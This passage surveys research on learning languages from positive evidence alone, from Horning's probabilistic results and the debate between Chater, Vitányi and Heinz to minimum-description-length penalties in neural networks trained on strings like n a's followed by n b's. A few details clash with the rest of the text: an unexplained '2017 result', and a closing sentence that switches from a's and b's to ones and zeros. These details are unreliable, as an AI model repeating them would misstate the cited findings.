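Vitányi and Chater conclude from results like Horning's that learning exceptions from positive examples poses no logical problem for children. If a child hears independent random draws from a suitable probability distribution over sentences, a learner exists that will, with probability 1, eventually settle on exactly that distribution. That learner will then also have learned that "I enjoy to sing" is not English.

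A biased coin illustrates how probability can take the place of negative examples. A learner can go through a list of all fractions and guess the first one that is close enough to the observed share of heads. If the tolerance shrinks slowly enough, the learner eventually rejects every wrong fraction listed before the right one, and then stays with the right one.

In 2007, Chater and Vitányi proved a similar result for an ideal learner that finds the shortest description of everything it hears, which no algorithm can do. *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered* (Hsu, Chater and Vitányi, 2013) reviews what a preference for short descriptions can achieve, including good predictions and judgements of grammaticality. *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition* (2010) claimed that an algorithm could learn any computable linguistic structure. *Algorithmic Identification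 of Probabilities* (2013) acknowledges an error in an earlier version, pointed out by Laurent Bienvenu. The 2017 result is narrower than the 2010 claim. It covers a restricted class of distributions, which still includes those of context-free grammars whose rules have fractions as probabilities.

Heinz objects that learning succeeds because of the assumption about the source, not because the learner is sensitive to statistics. Gold's positive result for texts produced by a primitive recursive rule involves no probabilities. Heinz also doubts that one fixed distribution generates every sentence a person hears in a lifetime, since what people say depends on their circumstances.

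The results for arbitrary distributions show that Heinz is right about the mathematics. But a learner doesn't need the assumption to be exactly true. Horning, who called independent sampling "the really strong condition", noted that the theorem also holds if successive strings depend on one another, provided their relative frequencies converge. He thought independence was almost certainly a valid assumption for photographs of particle tracks, perhaps a good approximation for speech, and wrong for some other applications. In 2010 Heinz knew of no research on whether a fixed process generates what children hear.

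Heinz also objects that such a learner can learn too much. A hypothetical language might place adjectives after the noun if their number is even and before it if their number is odd. Given enough examples, the ideal learner would acquire this rule, but Heinz expects that children never would. Defenders could reply that childhood is too short for the evidence to outweigh the advantage of a simpler rule, such as allowing adjectives in either position. To test that reply, they would have to say how many examples the learner needs.

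Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023), in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, add that every known method for learning all computable languages needs impractical amounts of time and data. They conclude that children must have a restricted set of hypotheses, and count this as support for innate knowledge of grammar. The need for some restriction is well established, but the inference to innate knowledge of grammar is weaker, because a strong preference for short descriptions also narrows a learner's choices and isn't specific to language.

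### Neural networks trained on positive strings

Neural networks that predict the next symbol of a string usually learn from positive examples only. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the bits needed to encode the examples. To prevent over-fitting, engineers often add a penalty for large weights. An L1 penalty sums the weights' absolute values, and an L2 penalty sums their squares.

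Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, compared these penalties with a penalty on the number of bits needed to describe the whole network. They trained networks on 500 strings of n a's followed by n b's, where each a was followed by another with probability 0.7. A network of 139 bits solves this task exactly. The researchers added it to a large population of networks, which evolved through random changes and selection, with a different penalty in each run. The test strings included every n up to 1,000 more than the largest in training.

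| Penalty | Bits for the final network | Bits for the training strings | Excess over the best possible test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Exact network at the start) | 139 | 1,531.8 | 0.0% |
| Description length | 139 | 1,529.4 | 0.1% |
| L1 | 460 | 1,498.1 | 0.2% |
| L2 | 600 | 1,514.7 | 11.4% |
| None, with a cap on size | 430 | 1,488.2 | 13.0% |

Without a penalty, evolution replaced the exact network with one that saves 44 bits on the training strings but takes 291 more bits to describe. Only the description-length penalty prevents this replacement. The L1 result looks better than it is because that network gave some correct symbols a probability of zero, which Abudy and colleagues replaced with a tiny positive number to avoid an infinite score.

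The experiment shows that the exact network survives under the description-length penalty, but not that a search could find it from scratch. The penalty's advantage also depended on the setting. When only the network's weights could change, all the penalties came within 0.2% of the best possible score on this language. With two kinds of brackets to match, however, the excess over the best possible score was 0.0% for description length, 2.8% for L1 and 11.2% for L2.

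Description length can also favour a network that is too simple. When the network's structure could change, minimising description length replaced the exact 579-bit network for two kinds of brackets with a 327-bit one whose test score was 2% worse. The smaller network saved 252 bits of description and fit the 500 strings only about 9 bits worse.

Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps in the direction that most reduces the error. Abudy and colleagues could not use it with their penalty because the penalty changes in jumps. With the usual penalties or none, gradient descent moved the weights away from the exact solution, though the test scores for a's and b's worsened by less than half a percentage point.

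In 2025, R. Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths tried to give a network a preference for simple languages through its starting weights. They briefly trained an LSTM, a recurrent network with memory cells, on each of 25,000 languages drawn from a Bayesian prior that favours short definitions. After each language, they adjusted the starting weights to make the next one easier to learn. On 56 test languages, the network seemed to match the Bayesian learner from Yang and Piantadosi's *One Model for the Learning of Language* (2017), which builds definitions of languages from simple operations.

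In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, Well and colleagues (2026) object that training on each test language starts from favourable weights but still minimises only the bits for the examples, with no penalty for complexity. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped this training after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues continued to about 50 passes, the network kept improving on the training strings but got worse on a million test strings, most clearly for languages in which few test strings had appeared in training.

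They also questioned the measure of success, which covered only the 25 most frequent strings of each language. For the language of n a's followed by n b's, they checked whether the network predicted the end of the string at the right moment for every n up to 1,000.

| Training strings | Largest n in training | Score on the 25 most frequent strings | Largest n with the end in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|
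| 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.84 | 39 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 1 | 38 |
| 10,000 | 25 | 1 | 42 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 1 | 45 |

The network generalises well beyond its examples, but training on a hundred times as many strings raised the limit on n only from 38 to 45. Yang and Piantadosi's learner finds the exact grammar from 1,000 strings, so it places the end correctly for every n. An LSTM could do the same, since suitable weights exist, but for larger n the trained network predicts the end too early, and by a growing margin. It ends strings while they still have more ones than zeros, so they belong to 1^n0^m but not to 1^n0^n.
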